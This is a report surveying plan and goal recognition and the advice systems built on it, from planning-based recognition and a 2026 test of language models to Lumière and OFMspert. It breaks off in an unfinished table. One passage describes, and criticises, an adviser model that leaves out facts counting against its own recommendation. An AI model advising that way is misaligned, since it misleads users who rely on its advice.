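Planning programs, which find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, had existed for decades before anyone used an ordinary one for recognition. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) gave the program a list of possible goals and replaced the plan library with a description of the starting situation and of each action's requirements, effects and numerical weight. A goal explains the observations if at least one of the plans that reach it with the lowest total weight contains the observed actions in the right order.

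In one example, an agent is rearranging a single pile of six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. The program sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. An agent spelling "year" doesn't need T, and one spelling "yeast" would leave it on the table as the base of the tower, so picking T up again would waste effort in either case. The shortest plan can include all three moves only if the word is "tray", because T then has to go on top.

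This version required the person to be perfectly rational. A single wasted step could rule out every goal on the list, including the right one. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, removed the requirement by turning costs into probabilities. For each goal, the program makes two plans. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other is the cheapest plan that does not. It then subtracts:

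Δ = cost of the best plan that fits the observations − cost of the best plan that does not

From this difference it calculates the likelihood:

P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

If the two plans have the same cost, Δ is zero and the likelihood is 0.5. If the observed actions are a detour for that goal, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls. If avoiding those actions would be a detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises towards one. The program then applies Bayes' rule with the priors the designer supplied.

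Ramírez and Geffner show that comparing the plan that fits the observations with the optimal plan overall loses information. Imagine an agent that can move only up, down, left or right and whose first move is up. One possible goal is directly above it, one is above and to the left, and one is above and to the right. Moving up is part of a shortest path to all three, so this comparison gives a difference of zero each time. But an agent heading for either side goal could have begun by moving sideways without lengthening its path, whereas any first move other than up would have added two steps to the path to the goal directly above. With β at 1 and equal priors, their method therefore gives the goal directly above a probability of about 0.47 and the other two about 0.27 each.

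In a longer example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals, A to F, along a path that is not the shortest way to any of them. The 2009 version of the method would therefore have rejected all six. After six moves, the shortest path to A that includes those moves is about 3.2 longer than the shortest that avoids them, while the difference for C is only about 0.8. With β at 1, the observed moves are between seven and eight times as likely if the agent is heading for C as if it is heading for A. The program rates A, B and C as most likely early on, C and D after the seventh step, and E, the true goal, after the eleventh.

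The method needs an accurate description of the task rather than a plan library. Designers who already have a library can translate it into such a description, provided that no plan in the library contains itself, but they cannot generally translate the other way. The calculation uses an approximation that can mislead, because it compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many equally good plans there are of each kind. Suppose there are four equally good plans for a goal and only one includes the observed actions. A person choosing among them at random would perform those actions a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half. Ramírez and Geffner consider this approximation acceptable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plans rarely tie.

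### How often the inferences are right

Experiments with people show how much a machine could learn from an action even with a perfect method. For *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) recruited 100 people online and excluded five for abnormal responses. The participants first played 23 rounds of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target square. Nine of the puzzles had no solution. The participants then judged which of two possible targets another player was aiming for.

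In some puzzles, the two targets called for different moves at one key step. When the participants played these puzzles themselves, 88% made the move the researchers expected. If the two targets were equally common, an observer who saw only that move and always named the matching target would be right about 88% of the time. The remaining errors would occur because players do not always make the move that best suits their goal, so a better recogniser could not remove many of them.

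Zhang and colleagues also asked participants for judgments before they had seen any moves. When only one target was reachable, participants chose it 61% of the time. This figure measures their expectations rather than their accuracy, because there was no actual player whose goal they could identify. It suggests that a realistic prior should slightly favour achievable goals, whereas most recognisers either treat all goals as equally likely or discard impossible ones. Once participants had seen some moves, whether a target was reachable hardly affected their judgments.

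People also drew some information from pauses. As players, the participants thought for about 2.8 seconds when the target was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was harder, so a long pause is evidence for the harder target. A program that records a user's commands but not their timing cannot use this evidence.

Language models offer another way to recognise goals. They are trained on a great deal of text about how people get things done, so they might not need a library or a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four standard planning tasks, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received a formal description of the task, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan, but no worked examples. It had to score every goal and name the goal or goals with the highest score. An answer counted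 as correct if the true goal was among those named.

For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It selects the goal for which the largest share of landmarks appears among the observed actions.

| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions seen | With 50% | With 100% | Average number of goals named at 10% |
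|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 0.1 |

When there is little evidence, GPT-OSS, a small model that can run on a desktop computer, seems to beat the landmark program easily by naming almost five goals per problem, from an average of 14.5 candidates. Picking five goals out of fifteen at random would include the right one a third of the time. When Gusmão and colleagues also counted how many of the named goals were right, the landmark program led by 39% to 28% at that stage. With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS was slightly ahead on this measure, at 94% to 89%.

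GPT-4o gained almost nothing from additional evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the model relied on its general knowledge of which goals are plausible and failed to update on what it saw. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. Qwen failed mostly because it often returned no usable answer.

It is harder to explain why GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did so much worse than a small one. One likely reason is that it wrote much less before finishing. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, not many more than it needed for the answer itself. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to score the goals first and justify the scores later. The experiment is therefore better evidence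 of how models perform when they answer quickly than of the best they can do. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether reasoning first would help.

The test was also easier than real use in some respects. Every observed action was accurate, and the true goal was always on the list. The researchers drew the visible actions at random from the whole plan, whereas an assistant that has to help early sees only the first steps. Even a 10% sample could include a revealing step from near the end of the plan.

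### Several goals, changed goals and unlisted goals

People often pursue several goals at once and switch between them. The hunter with the cheque is one example. Similarly, an airline crew with a sick passenger may also be worried about the weather. The table for the crew has no row for both concerns together, so the assistant would divide the probability between two intentions that are both correct. A designer can add a row for each combination, but ten goals already give 1,023 possible combinations.

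A person may also abandon a goal. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. If a program assumes she had one goal throughout, it has to treat half of her walk as a mistake. One of their models therefore allows the goal to change, and another allows for smaller goals on the way to the final one.

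In the airline example, suppose the passenger recovers and the crew ask for a gate at their original destination. The likelihood of this request is 0.5 if they mean to continue and 0.05 if they mean to divert for either reason. An assistant that assumes a fixed intention would raise the probability of continuing from 0.08 to only 0.47, because the earlier questions still count in full. If it instead allows a one-in-five chance that the crew have chosen afresh since their last action, the probability rises to 0.72. But a single odd action can then mislead the assistant more easily. If the goal may change completely at every step, only the person's latest action counts.

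The most awkward errors occur when the true goal is not on the list. Suppose the crew are diverting because of a fuel leak, which the designer forgot to include, and after looking up the weather they ask whether the airport has a repair hangar. This request would be very unlikely under any of the listed intentions, with a likelihood of, say, 0.002 for a weather diversion and 0.001 for the other two. Because the probabilities of the listed intentions must add up to one, the assistant would raise the probability of a weather diversion to 0.69, even though the request fits none of them well.

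The assistant could detect the problem by checking the total before scaling, which is the probability it assigned to the observed actions. In the fuel-leak case, this total is 0.00035, compared with 0.0435 when the crew asked about hospitals. A very low total suggests the problem but does not prove it, because the crew may have done something unusual for an ordinary reason.

Plan libraries have the same weakness. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) observes that systems relying on a complete set of stored plans fail when they encounter a new plan, and proposes supplying the missing information on demand. Recognition by planning can handle a new route to a known goal but not a new goal. A language model might be able to suggest goals that no designer had listed, but Gusmão and colleagues always gave the model a list of goals, so their experiment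 does not test this.

### Mistaken beliefs and missing observations

Most recognisers infer a person's intentions from the actual state of the world, but she acts on her beliefs about it, which may be wrong. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem in their mazes by assuming that the agent could see everything. Ramírez and Geffner likewise assume that the person and the observer both know the full starting situation.

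Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. A security guard watches a man walk up to a locked conference room and stop outside it for a long time. The guard can easily guess that the man wanted to go in and did not know the room was locked. A standard planning program would discard that goal at the start, because no plan achieves it, and would infer that he was on his way to the lounge next to the door.

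A more advanced recogniser can infer the person's beliefs along with her goals, but this creates a new ambiguity. If a driver heads towards a closed bridge, she may want to reach the town on the other side and not know about the closure, or she may know about it and be visiting someone on this side. Her route fits both explanations equally well. The more freely a program can attribute false beliefs to people, the more goals it can fit to any action, so it needs some evidence of what the person has seen or been told. False beliefs are particularly relevant to an advice-giving system because it may need to correct them.

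The observer may also be missing information. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (Saborío and Hertzberg, 2024) describes a factory robot that fetches parts for a worker. Two products may share almost all their parts, and the robot may be away on another job when the worker picks up the one part that differs. More computation cannot make up for that missed observation. Saborío and Hertzberg therefore let the robot choose actions partly for the information they provide, such as going to look at what the worker is assembling, although this takes time it could have spent fetching parts.

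### Wrong assumptions about rationality

Programs that infer goals by assuming people act efficiently need a good estimate, β, of how consistently they do. Suppose the woman leaving her office wants the canteen but turns right, the longer way round. With β at 0.5, the program still gives the canteen a probability of 0.12, and her next few steps can correct the mistake. Raising β to 2 lowers that probability to about 1 in 3,000, and the program will need much more evidence to recover. But if β is too low, the program treats sensible actions as little better than random and takes too long to reach any conclusion.

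No value of β helps if the program misjudges how desirable each action is to the person. The woman may have turned right because that corridor has windows, or because she wanted to avoid a colleague. If she does this every day, it is a preference and not noise, and a program that counts only steps will make the same error every day. A system could learn her habits over months of working with her, but at first it has to assume that she is typical.

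People also plan less far ahead than many programs assume. When participants in the Sokoban study faced an impossible puzzle, most started moving and took about 15 steps on average before giving up. A planner that works out the whole puzzle in advance would never take those steps. Zhang and colleagues used one that looks a limited distance ahead as it goes. It behaved more like the participants but took about 36 steps to stop. The researchers suggest that people are impatient in online experiments. If so, the right model of a person would depend on how much she cares about the task, which the recogniser would also have to estimate.

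### The cost of computing

Recognition by planning requires two plans for every candidate goal, so a list of 20 goals means 40 planning problems. In Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 tests, a planner that guaranteed optimal plans took about 20 minutes to recognise which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks when given 10% of the actions, and 35 minutes when given all of them. Computers are faster now, but planning problems grow so quickly with the number of objects and actions that faster hardware helps only to a limited extent.

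A quicker planner that accepts the first plan it finds cut the time to under a minute. But its plans sometimes had higher costs than necessary, which distorts the cost differences the method depends on. With 10% of the actions visible, the true goal was never among those it ranked highest, and with 30% visible, it was among them in only half the cases. A planner that kept improving its plans for four minutes did as well as the slowest one, except when only 10% of the actions were visible.

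The landmark program in the 2026 comparison took 2 to 5 seconds per problem, because it never makes a full plan. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 took 5 to 18 seconds, and GPT-OSS, running on the researchers' own hardware, usually took 1 to 2 minutes. These times would be fast enough for an assistant that advises on a diversion, but too slow for one that has to react to a push on the control wheel.

Designers can also calculate the costs of plans offline, as *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* recommends, so that the program only has to look them up while it observes someone's actions. This suits a building whose layout doesn't change. On an aircraft, the cost of reaching each airport changes with the fuel, wind and weather, so the stored figures may be out of date by the time the crew consider diverting.

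## How help and dialogue systems turned inferred plans into advice

Once a program has inferred what someone is trying to do, it still has to decide what to tell them. It may need to explain where their attempt went wrong, supply a fact they did not know to ask for, or warn them that their plan cannot work. Researchers studied these problems mostly one at a time between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, often in programs that helped people use other software. Most demonstrated their systems on a handful of worked examples, and few measured whether the advice helped users.

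### Finding the mistake behind a failed attempt

MACSYMA was a large program for manipulating algebraic expressions, and users who ran into difficulty could call a separate program, Michael Genesereth's Advisor. *An Automated Consultant for MACSYMA* (Genesereth, 1977) identifies one source of trouble as commands that resemble ordinary mathematics without quite matching it. The command COEFF, for instance, only approximates what a mathematician means by a coefficient.

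Suppose a user has the expression (x + 1)(x + 3) and wants the coefficient of x². The expression expands to x² + 4x + 3, so the answer is 1. But COEFF does not expand the expression first, so it finds no x² and returns 0. The user sees a wrong answer and does not know which of her steps caused it.

The Advisor first needed the user to state her goal. In *A User Modelling Approach to Computer Based Advice Generation*, Lewis (1990) describes how a problem-solving program called MUSER then worked down from the goal to the commands that could achieve it, while the Advisor fitted the commands she had actually typed into the result. Her mistake was probably at the point where they stopped fitting. Her commands would make sense if she believed that COEFF works on any expression. Other false beliefs could have produced the same commands, so the Advisor asked her whether she held this one before accepting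 it as the explanation.

In this report's terms, the Advisor was told the goal and inferred the plan. It treated a mistake as a departure from a correct solution, so it did not need a list of known mistakes. DEBUGGY, a program that analysed children's subtraction, relied on known mistakes. Its designers studied children's errors in detail and stored faulty rules alongside the correct ones. The program then looked for a small set of rules that would reproduce a child's answers.

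The Advisor assumed that the user was pursuing one goal by one plan, that every command belonged to that plan, and that the user would notice when something was wrong. The program could not handle loops or user-defined functions. Lewis reviews it at length but mentions no trial with users.

### Answering the goal behind a question

A person who asks a question may not know everything she needs to ask. James Allen and Raymond Perrault worked on this problem in *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980), using exchanges from the information desk of a Toronto railway station. In one, a passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk replies, "3:15 at gate 7," giving her the gate even though she had asked only for the time.

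Their program arrived at the same reply by treating the question as a step in a plan. Someone who asks for a departure time presumably wants to know it, and knowing it helps her be at the train when it leaves, which she must do to board. The program also reasoned toward the question from the two goals it attributed to people at the desk, boarding a train and meeting one. It rated each partial explanation and lowered the rating if the passenger would have to do something impossible or pointless. When a chain of reasoning from the question met one from a goal, the program had inferred a plan.

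It then searched the plan for obstacles, meaning steps the passenger could not take without help. To board the train, she had to know when it left and where it left from. The program learned of one of these obstacles from her question and inferred the other from the plan.

The same reasoning works when the question is only a sentence fragment. A passenger who asks "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" does not say what she wants to know. The word "to" suggests that she means to board the train, and she already knows the time, so she needs to know the gate.

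The program had only two goals to choose from, so recognition was easy, and a clerk who told everyone the time and gate would have done almost as well. The program would be more useful at a desk where people wanted many different things and telling everyone everything would take too long. Allen and Perrault showed that it could produce sensible replies to selected questions, but they did not measure how well it would handle a day's worth of passengers.

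### Following a goal across several questions

A passenger at the desk may need only one exchange, but a student planning a degree asks a series of questions. Sandra Carberry's 1980s program TRACK built a tree of the student's goals as the conversation went on. For each new question, it worked out which goals the question could serve and attached one of them to the tree, preferring goals close to what the student had just been discussing.

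Suppose a student asks which courses satisfy the science requirement, and then asks when the geology course meets. The second question alone could come from someone who wants to borrow the lecture room, but after the first it probably means that the student is considering geology to satisfy the requirement. An adviser who has followed the conversation can add that geology also has a laboratory class on Fridays.

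A program that uses its earlier conclusions to interpret new questions can be misled by its own mistakes. If the student was asking about geology for a friend, the program will interpret her later questions in the light of a plan she does not have. Carberry pointed out in *User Models: The Problem of Disparity* (1986) that earlier work had assumed that the system's version of the plan always matched the user's. She proposed that the system record what kind of support it had for each part of the inferred plan. When a later question did not fit, the system could then treat the parts it had guessed as more likely to be wrong than the parts the student had stated.

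This repair depends on noticing the misfit. *The Need to Address Plan Misinference During Dialogues* describes a 1992 proposal by Traum and Hinkelman to make this check routine by requiring some positive evidence from the listener before an utterance counts as understood. If the student answers the remark about Fridays by asking whether she can switch to another laboratory group, the adviser has such evidence, but if she says nothing, it should be less sure of its guess.

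Carberry illustrated her methods with example conversations about university courses. Blaylock (2002), in *Managing Communicative Intentions in Dialogue Using a Collaborative Problem-Solving Model*, objected that most dialogue systems could only follow conversations in which one party directed the other, and that they covered either making a plan or carrying one out, but not both. A student who calls from the registration queue because geology is full has to change her plan while carrying it out.

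### When the user's plan is wrong

TRACK and the railway program largely relied on the assumption that the user's plan would work and that she lacked only information. Martha Pollack showed in 1986 why an adviser cannot assume this. In one of her examples, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading her mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. Unlike the user, the adviser knows that Tom is the system manager and that permissions do not apply to system managers.

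A program that matches questions against a library of workable plans will not find her plan there, because setting permissions never keeps out a system manager. It will either fail to recognise the plan or match the question to a different one. If it ignores the plan and gives her the command, she will wrongly believe that her mail is private.

Pollack treated a user's plan as a set of beliefs and intentions that the adviser need not share. On this account, the user intends to perform certain acts, believes she can perform them, and believes they will achieve her goal. The right reply depends on which belief is false. If the computer has no faculty-only setting, the adviser has no command to give her. If the setting exists but won't keep Tom out, the adviser can give her the command and warn her of this.

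The program looked for the user's false belief by comparing her reasoning with a true rule, that a faculty-only setting keeps other people out unless they are system managers. Her reasoning matches the rule except that it leaves out system managers, so the program can infer that she does not know about this exception or wrongly thinks it does not apply. The method works when the user's reasoning is nearly right. Pollack contrasts this with someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on his head. An adviser cannot reconstruct any plan from that question and can only ask what he means. Pollack implemented the theory in a small demonstration program that handled questions about computer mail.

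Quilici, Dyer and Flowers, in *Recognizing and Responding to Plan-Oriented Misconceptions*, applied a similar idea to novice computer users. Their method checks whether the adviser shares the user's belief and, if not, looks for an explanation of why the belief is false. They thought a cooperative reply should also address any missing or mistaken beliefs that led to the error. If the mail user learns only that the setting won't stop Tom, she may make the same mistake with her next file, but she probably won't if she also learns that system managers can read everything.

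The adviser may also be wrong, for example if Tom gave up the manager's job last week. Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Carberry (1994), in *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues*, point out that a consultant usually knows more about the subject, while the user knows more about her own circumstances and preferences. They therefore had the system negotiate when it disagreed with a user's suggestion, instead of overruling her or automatically giving in.

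### Advising a user who has not asked

All these programs waited for the user to say something. But people often do not know that they need help, and a user can get by for years on a few basic commands without discovering others that would save her time. Even the UNIX Consultant, an elaborate Berkeley program that answered questions about the operating system in ordinary English, mainly helped people who knew what to ask. It estimated each user's expertise and each fact's difficulty, and its answers left out what she probably already knew.

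WIZARD, a help program for VAX/VMS, volunteered advice to users. It treated copying a file and then deleting the original as a clumsy way of renaming it. Jerrams-Smith's SUSI also volunteered advice, but was meant to behave like a friend who looks over the user's shoulder and mostly keeps quiet. Lewis criticised both programs for only recognising stored sequences of inefficient commands and taking little account of what the user was doing or believed.

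Lewis's own program monitored people's use of UNIX for signs of trouble. He adapted the chart parser, a technique for analysing sentences, by treating commands as words and plans as sentences. A chart parser records every fragment it has recognised, so several readings can stay open at once. If a user makes a new directory, looks through an old one, and then copies a file into the new one, the parser can assign the first and third actions to one plan and the second to another, and keep both open until more commands arrive. The program could therefore follow unfinished or intermingled plans without being given a goal.

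Lewis studied what users get wrong by examining logs of ordinary UNIX sessions and giving people problems to solve. He sorted what he found into misconceptions, gaps in knowledge, errors and habits. He classed copying a file and then removing the original, which WIZARD would have corrected, as a habit. His observations show what kinds of trouble users have, but not whether they would want a program to interrupt them about it.

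In Lewis's worked examples, the program traces a problem to a possible typing error, a wrong file path, or a misconception about a command. It can only infer beliefs that would explain the user's commands, and she may not hold them. Lewis thought the advice would be useful either way. If the user does hold the belief, she learns what is wrong with it, and if she doesn't, the explanation still gives her somewhere to start looking. That defence is fair when she has just received an error message, but weaker when her commands have worked, because a mistaken explanation then creates a problem for her.

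Lewis also responded to Lucy Suchman, who reported in 1987 that the photocopier users she studied often had no complete plan and chose each action in response to what the machine had just done. She compared them to Trukese sailors, who set out for a destination without plotting a course and steer by the wind, waves and stars. Lewis accepted that many UNIX users behave like this, but replied that a recognised plan is still a useful framework for explaining to someone what she has done and could have done instead. His reply holds for advice about past actions, but gives little reason to trust a prediction of what a user without a plan will do next.

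### Revising advice that the user rejects

Users also reject advice, often because the adviser misjudged what they cared about. Pautler and Quilici (1998), in *A Computational Model Of Recognizing and Revising Inappropriate Advice*, observed that most earlier systems responded by explaining the same advice differently, as though the user had not understood it. They proposed a model that changes the advice instead.

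In their example, a user asks for the best way to remove a file, and the adviser has four methods to choose from. Its model of a typical user gives the most weight to not removing the wrong file (10 on a scale up to 10), slightly less to being able to get the file back (8), and none to avoiding questions from the computer or getting the file off the machine. For each method, the adviser multiplies the weight of each goal by a rating of how well the method serves it, and adds up the results. It calculates a second score the same way for speed and simplicity, and a third for conditions the user would have to meet first, such as finding a floppy disk. It then combines the three scores, giving half weight to the second and third.

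The user says that she does not want to answer questions, and later that she wants the file off the machine. Each time, the adviser raises the weight of the goal she has just stated from 0 to 10 and recalculates the scores. These scores follow from Pautler and Quilici's numbers.

| Way to remove the file | First score | After "no questions" | After "off the machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it outright | −45 | −20 | 5 |
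| Delete it after a confirming question | 13.5 | −11.5 | 13.5 |
| Move it to a temporary directory | 0.5 | 25.5 | 0.5 |
| Move it to a floppy disk | −12 | 13 | 38 |

The adviser therefore recommends the confirming question, then the temporary directory, then the floppy disk. The choice of 10 as the raised weight makes little difference here, because any weight above 2.6 for avoiding questions would have produced the first change, and any weight above 2.5 for getting the file off the machine would then have produced the second.

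The adviser also has to explain the new recommendation briefly. It compares the new method only with its previous suggestion, and leaves out what the user already knows or can work out. When it suggests the temporary directory, for example, it only needs to say that she will be able to recover the file. It can leave out that this method avoids questions, because she has just complained about them and would hardly expect another method that asks them.

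A more doubtful rule in the model has the adviser omit from its explanations every fact that counts against its recommendation, on the grounds that such facts would confuse the user. She does not learn that the temporary directory needs free space or that nothing will now stop her from removing the wrong file. Many UNIX systems also empty that directory automatically, so a user who relies on the promise of recovery may lose her file. An adviser could still mislead her even if it had inferred her goals correctly.

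Pautler and Quilici based the model on real conversations about UNIX but had not yet tested its predictions. One prediction was that people would find explanations built on these rules more cooperative than explanations that mention the biggest difference between two methods. They had set the weights by hand and suggested asking UNIX users to rank their goals in questionnaires.

### Why hand-built plan libraries did not scale

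The file-removal example covers one small task, but it needs 32 hand-written numbers to describe four methods, eight weights for what the user wants or wants to avoid, and three for balancing the results. Each new method requires eight more numbers, and each new goal requires one for every method. UNIX has hundreds of commands, which users also combine.

Lewis kept the task manageable by covering only commands that deal with files and directories, such as those for copying, listing and removing them. He left out pipes, which pass the output of one command to another. Pipes let users build complicated operations out of simple commands, which makes it hopeless to list every plan in advance.

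A program with gaps in its plan library may miss chances to help, and it may also treat a correct but unfamiliar method as a mistake. POISE, an assistant for office procedures, could reasonably treat unfamiliar actions as mistakes because only certain actions could begin a valid procedure. An action that neither continued a plan nor began a new one was probably an error. Lewis thought this approach would fail in UNIX, where users can reach the same goal in many legitimate ways. GUIDON II, a tutor for medical students, had a similar weakness. It compared a student's diagnosis with an expert system's and could not accept a different route that might also be correct.

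Listing wrong plans is harder still. WHY's designers, who built it to tutor students about the causes of rainfall, found that a few underlying faults could combine to produce many misconceptions, and they could not classify many of the students' errors. Genesereth's and Pollack's methods need no catalogue of mistakes because they derive each mistake from correct knowledge, but that knowledge must be complete. MUSER could locate a user's mistake reliably only if it could generate every plan that a novice might reasonably follow, which Lewis considered impossible in many fields.

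Very little of this work carried over from one subject to another. A description of MACSYMA's commands didn't help in advising on UNIX, and a new version of either program could make the old entries false. Researchers could build a library big enough to demonstrate an idea, but a product would have needed people to maintain its library for as long as the software was in use.

### Advice without a goal

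An adviser can sometimes help without knowing a person's goal. *Giving Advice to Agents with Hidden Goals* (Rosman and Ramamoorthy, 2014) gives the example of a visitor lost in a hospital. An automated adviser that does not know which ward she wants can still steer her away from the service corridors and towards the routes most people take. Rosman and Ramamoorthy left the goal out partly because working out the best advice for someone with a hidden goal belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

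Their adviser learns from experts who move around the same space on various errands. At each place, it counts how many of the experts' routes go in each direction and turns the counts into probabilities. If 17 of 20 routes go north from a certain spot and one goes in each of the other directions, it advises north with a probability of 0.85 and the others with 0.05 each. The experts' movements take the place of a plan library, so nobody has to write one.

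The adviser gives this advice only when the newcomer seems to need it. From her recent movements, it calculates the probability that she is moving as the experts do, as opposed to choosing directions at random, and uses this to predict her next step. It then measures how far the prediction differs from the advice:

D = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of direction a in the advice, q(a) is the predicted probability that the newcomer will take it unaided, and the sum runs over all directions. The adviser steps in if D is at least as large as a fixed threshold, which represents the trouble of giving advice and the annoyance of receiving it. Rosman and Ramamoorthy set the threshold at 0.5 in their main experiments. At the spot in the example, D is about 0.63 if the newcomer is 90% likely to be moving at random, so she gets advice. If she is 90% likely to be moving normally,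 D is about 0.01, so she gets none.

Tests of the method used simulated agents in a maze of 30 by 30 cells with eight possible goals. An agent scored 1,000 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. Every agent except the learning agent had 5,000 steps for each of 20 tasks.

| Simulated agent | Average score without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 50 | 900 |
| Moves at random but avoids walls | 50 | 750 |
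| Always turns left | 150 | 750 |
| Heads straight towards its goal | 100 | 800 |
| Learns by trial and error | 150 | 1,000 |
| Already knows the best route | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A random walker reached its goal in 1 of 20 tasks without advice and in 18 with it, but the test favoured the method. The experts had travelled to all eight of the goals that the newcomers might have. All the simulated agents except the learning agent followed advice whenever they received it, which people may not do. The learning agent used it only some of the time, to guide its exploration. And 5,000 steps is a lot for a maze of 900 cells, so an agent that wandered along the popular routes had a good chance of eventually finding its goal, though a hospital visitor would want to arrive sooner.

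The method also helps least where people most need directions. It can give firm advice in a corridor that everyone walks the same way. At a junction where equal numbers of experts go each way, its advice would be the same as choosing at random, so D is zero and it gives none. Helping a visitor there requires knowing where she is going. The method is therefore better suited to keeping people out of dead ends than to getting them to a particular place.

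### Lumière and the Office Assistant

The best-known program to offer unasked advice was the Office Assistant in Microsoft's Office 97. This animated character, a paper clip by default, offered help while people worked. It grew out of the Lumière research project, which Eric Horvitz and four colleagues described in *The Lumiere Project* in 1998.

The researchers first tested how well people could infer a user's goal and give useful advice. They gave volunteers spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched a copy of each volunteer's screen and typed advice. The experts could often work out what a volunteer was trying to do, though they remained uncertain. Volunteers took the advice seriously even when it was wrong, and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts then took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. A program can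 make the same mistake if it assumes that a user who follows its advice has the goal it inferred.

The Lumière prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel used probabilities instead of a library of complete plans. Its evidence included searching through menus, pausing, undoing an action, and opening a dialogue box and closing it again. It combined these signs with any text typed into the help box and a lasting profile of the user's skills to estimate what the user needed help with and how likely they were to want help. It offered help only if that likelihood passed a threshold the user could adjust.

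The product left out much of the prototype's design. It kept no lasting profile of the user and used only a narrow range of recent actions. It used probabilities to interpret typed questions, but did not combine the words with the user's actions as the prototype did. It used simple rules to decide when the character would interrupt, instead of estimating whether the user wanted help. Many people found the character maddening. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

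Its most notorious interruption came when a user typed "Dear" and a name, and the character said that the user seemed to be writing a letter. The program usually recognised this intention correctly, but most people who write letters know how to, and it had no good estimate of whether a particular user did. This failure is evidence against interrupting people on the basis of a recognised goal, and much weaker evidence against recognising goals. The animation and the repeated offers also annoyed people, so it is harder to tell how much the inference contributed to the failure.

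But the product's failure does not show that the prototype would have succeeded. Horvitz and his colleagues reported no controlled trial of the finished prototype with users. The experts in their study understood far more than any program of the time, yet they had misled people while watching the same screens. The complete system might well have interrupted less often, but nobody tested whether its guesses would have been good enough to justify the remaining interruptions.

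## Advisers for pilots and system operators

A pilot under fire may not have time even to read an unwanted offer of help, which someone writing a letter could ignore. Pilots and control-room operators also rarely tell their equipment what they are trying to achieve. An adviser has to infer this, often within seconds, mostly from control inputs such as switch presses, stick movements and requests for a display page.

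Pilots and system operators follow procedures, which gives the designers of their advisers one advantage over the makers of the Office Assistant. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes an associate system for US Army helicopters, whose pilots train extensively in procedures for most situations. A program for such pilots can keep a short list of what the crew should be doing now and compare each input with that list, which takes far less time than making new plans for every possible goal.

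### What a control input reveals

A pilot who lowers the landing gear is very probably preparing to land, but one who moves the stick to the left may be starting a turn or correcting for a gust. Stick movements are therefore good evidence of the pilot's motor intention at that moment, but much weaker evidence of the aim behind it.

Grace, in *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, ran into this difficulty when she tried to recognise manoeuvres from an aircraft's motion. Her program had a small library of steady conditions, such as level flight or a constant turn, and of the manoeuvres that lead from one to another. It divided each manoeuvre into stages of one second and looked for the most probable sequence of stages, which is the one that maximises the product of these two terms over the whole flight:

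P(stage now | previous stage) × P(observed motion | stage now)

The left-hand term favours stages that normally follow one another, so the program will not jump from level flight into the middle of a turn. The right-hand term measures how well each stage fits the aircraft's speed, angles and rates of rotation.

Two people each made 15 short flights in a simulator, following a "ghost plane" along a marked path, so Grace knew what they were trying to do. The program's answers stayed close to the aircraft's actual motion but often differed from the manoeuvre the ghost was flying, because the participants overcorrected as they tried to stay on the path. Grace concluded that she could not claim to have recognised the participants' intentions. She also ran the program only after the flights, so her results do not show whether it could run fast enough to use during a flight.

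Most advisers for crews and operators avoid the problem by looking for larger units of behaviour, such as opening a page, working through a checklist or replacing a component.

### OFMspert

In the late 1980s, Christine Mitchell's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an operator's assistant called OFMspert and tried it in a simulated NASA control room. The operators look after the computers and communication lines that handle satellite data. They watch for errors in the data, replace equipment that fails, and find equipment for unscheduled satellite contacts.

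*Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) explains the agent model the program relied on. The model divides the operator's work into functions, such as controlling the current missions, and divides these into subfunctions, tasks and single actions. It also records which events start or end each activity. For example, a hardware failure starts the replacement of the failed component. The designers of SPECTRA found human decisions too difficult to model for this purpose, but Mitchell's group needed to model only what a competent operator should be doing in each situation.

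OFMspert kept its current hypothesis about the operator in a working memory called a blackboard. *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) includes an example in which the program follows an operator looking after two satellites, PM and GEO.

| What happens | What OFMspert does |
|---|---|
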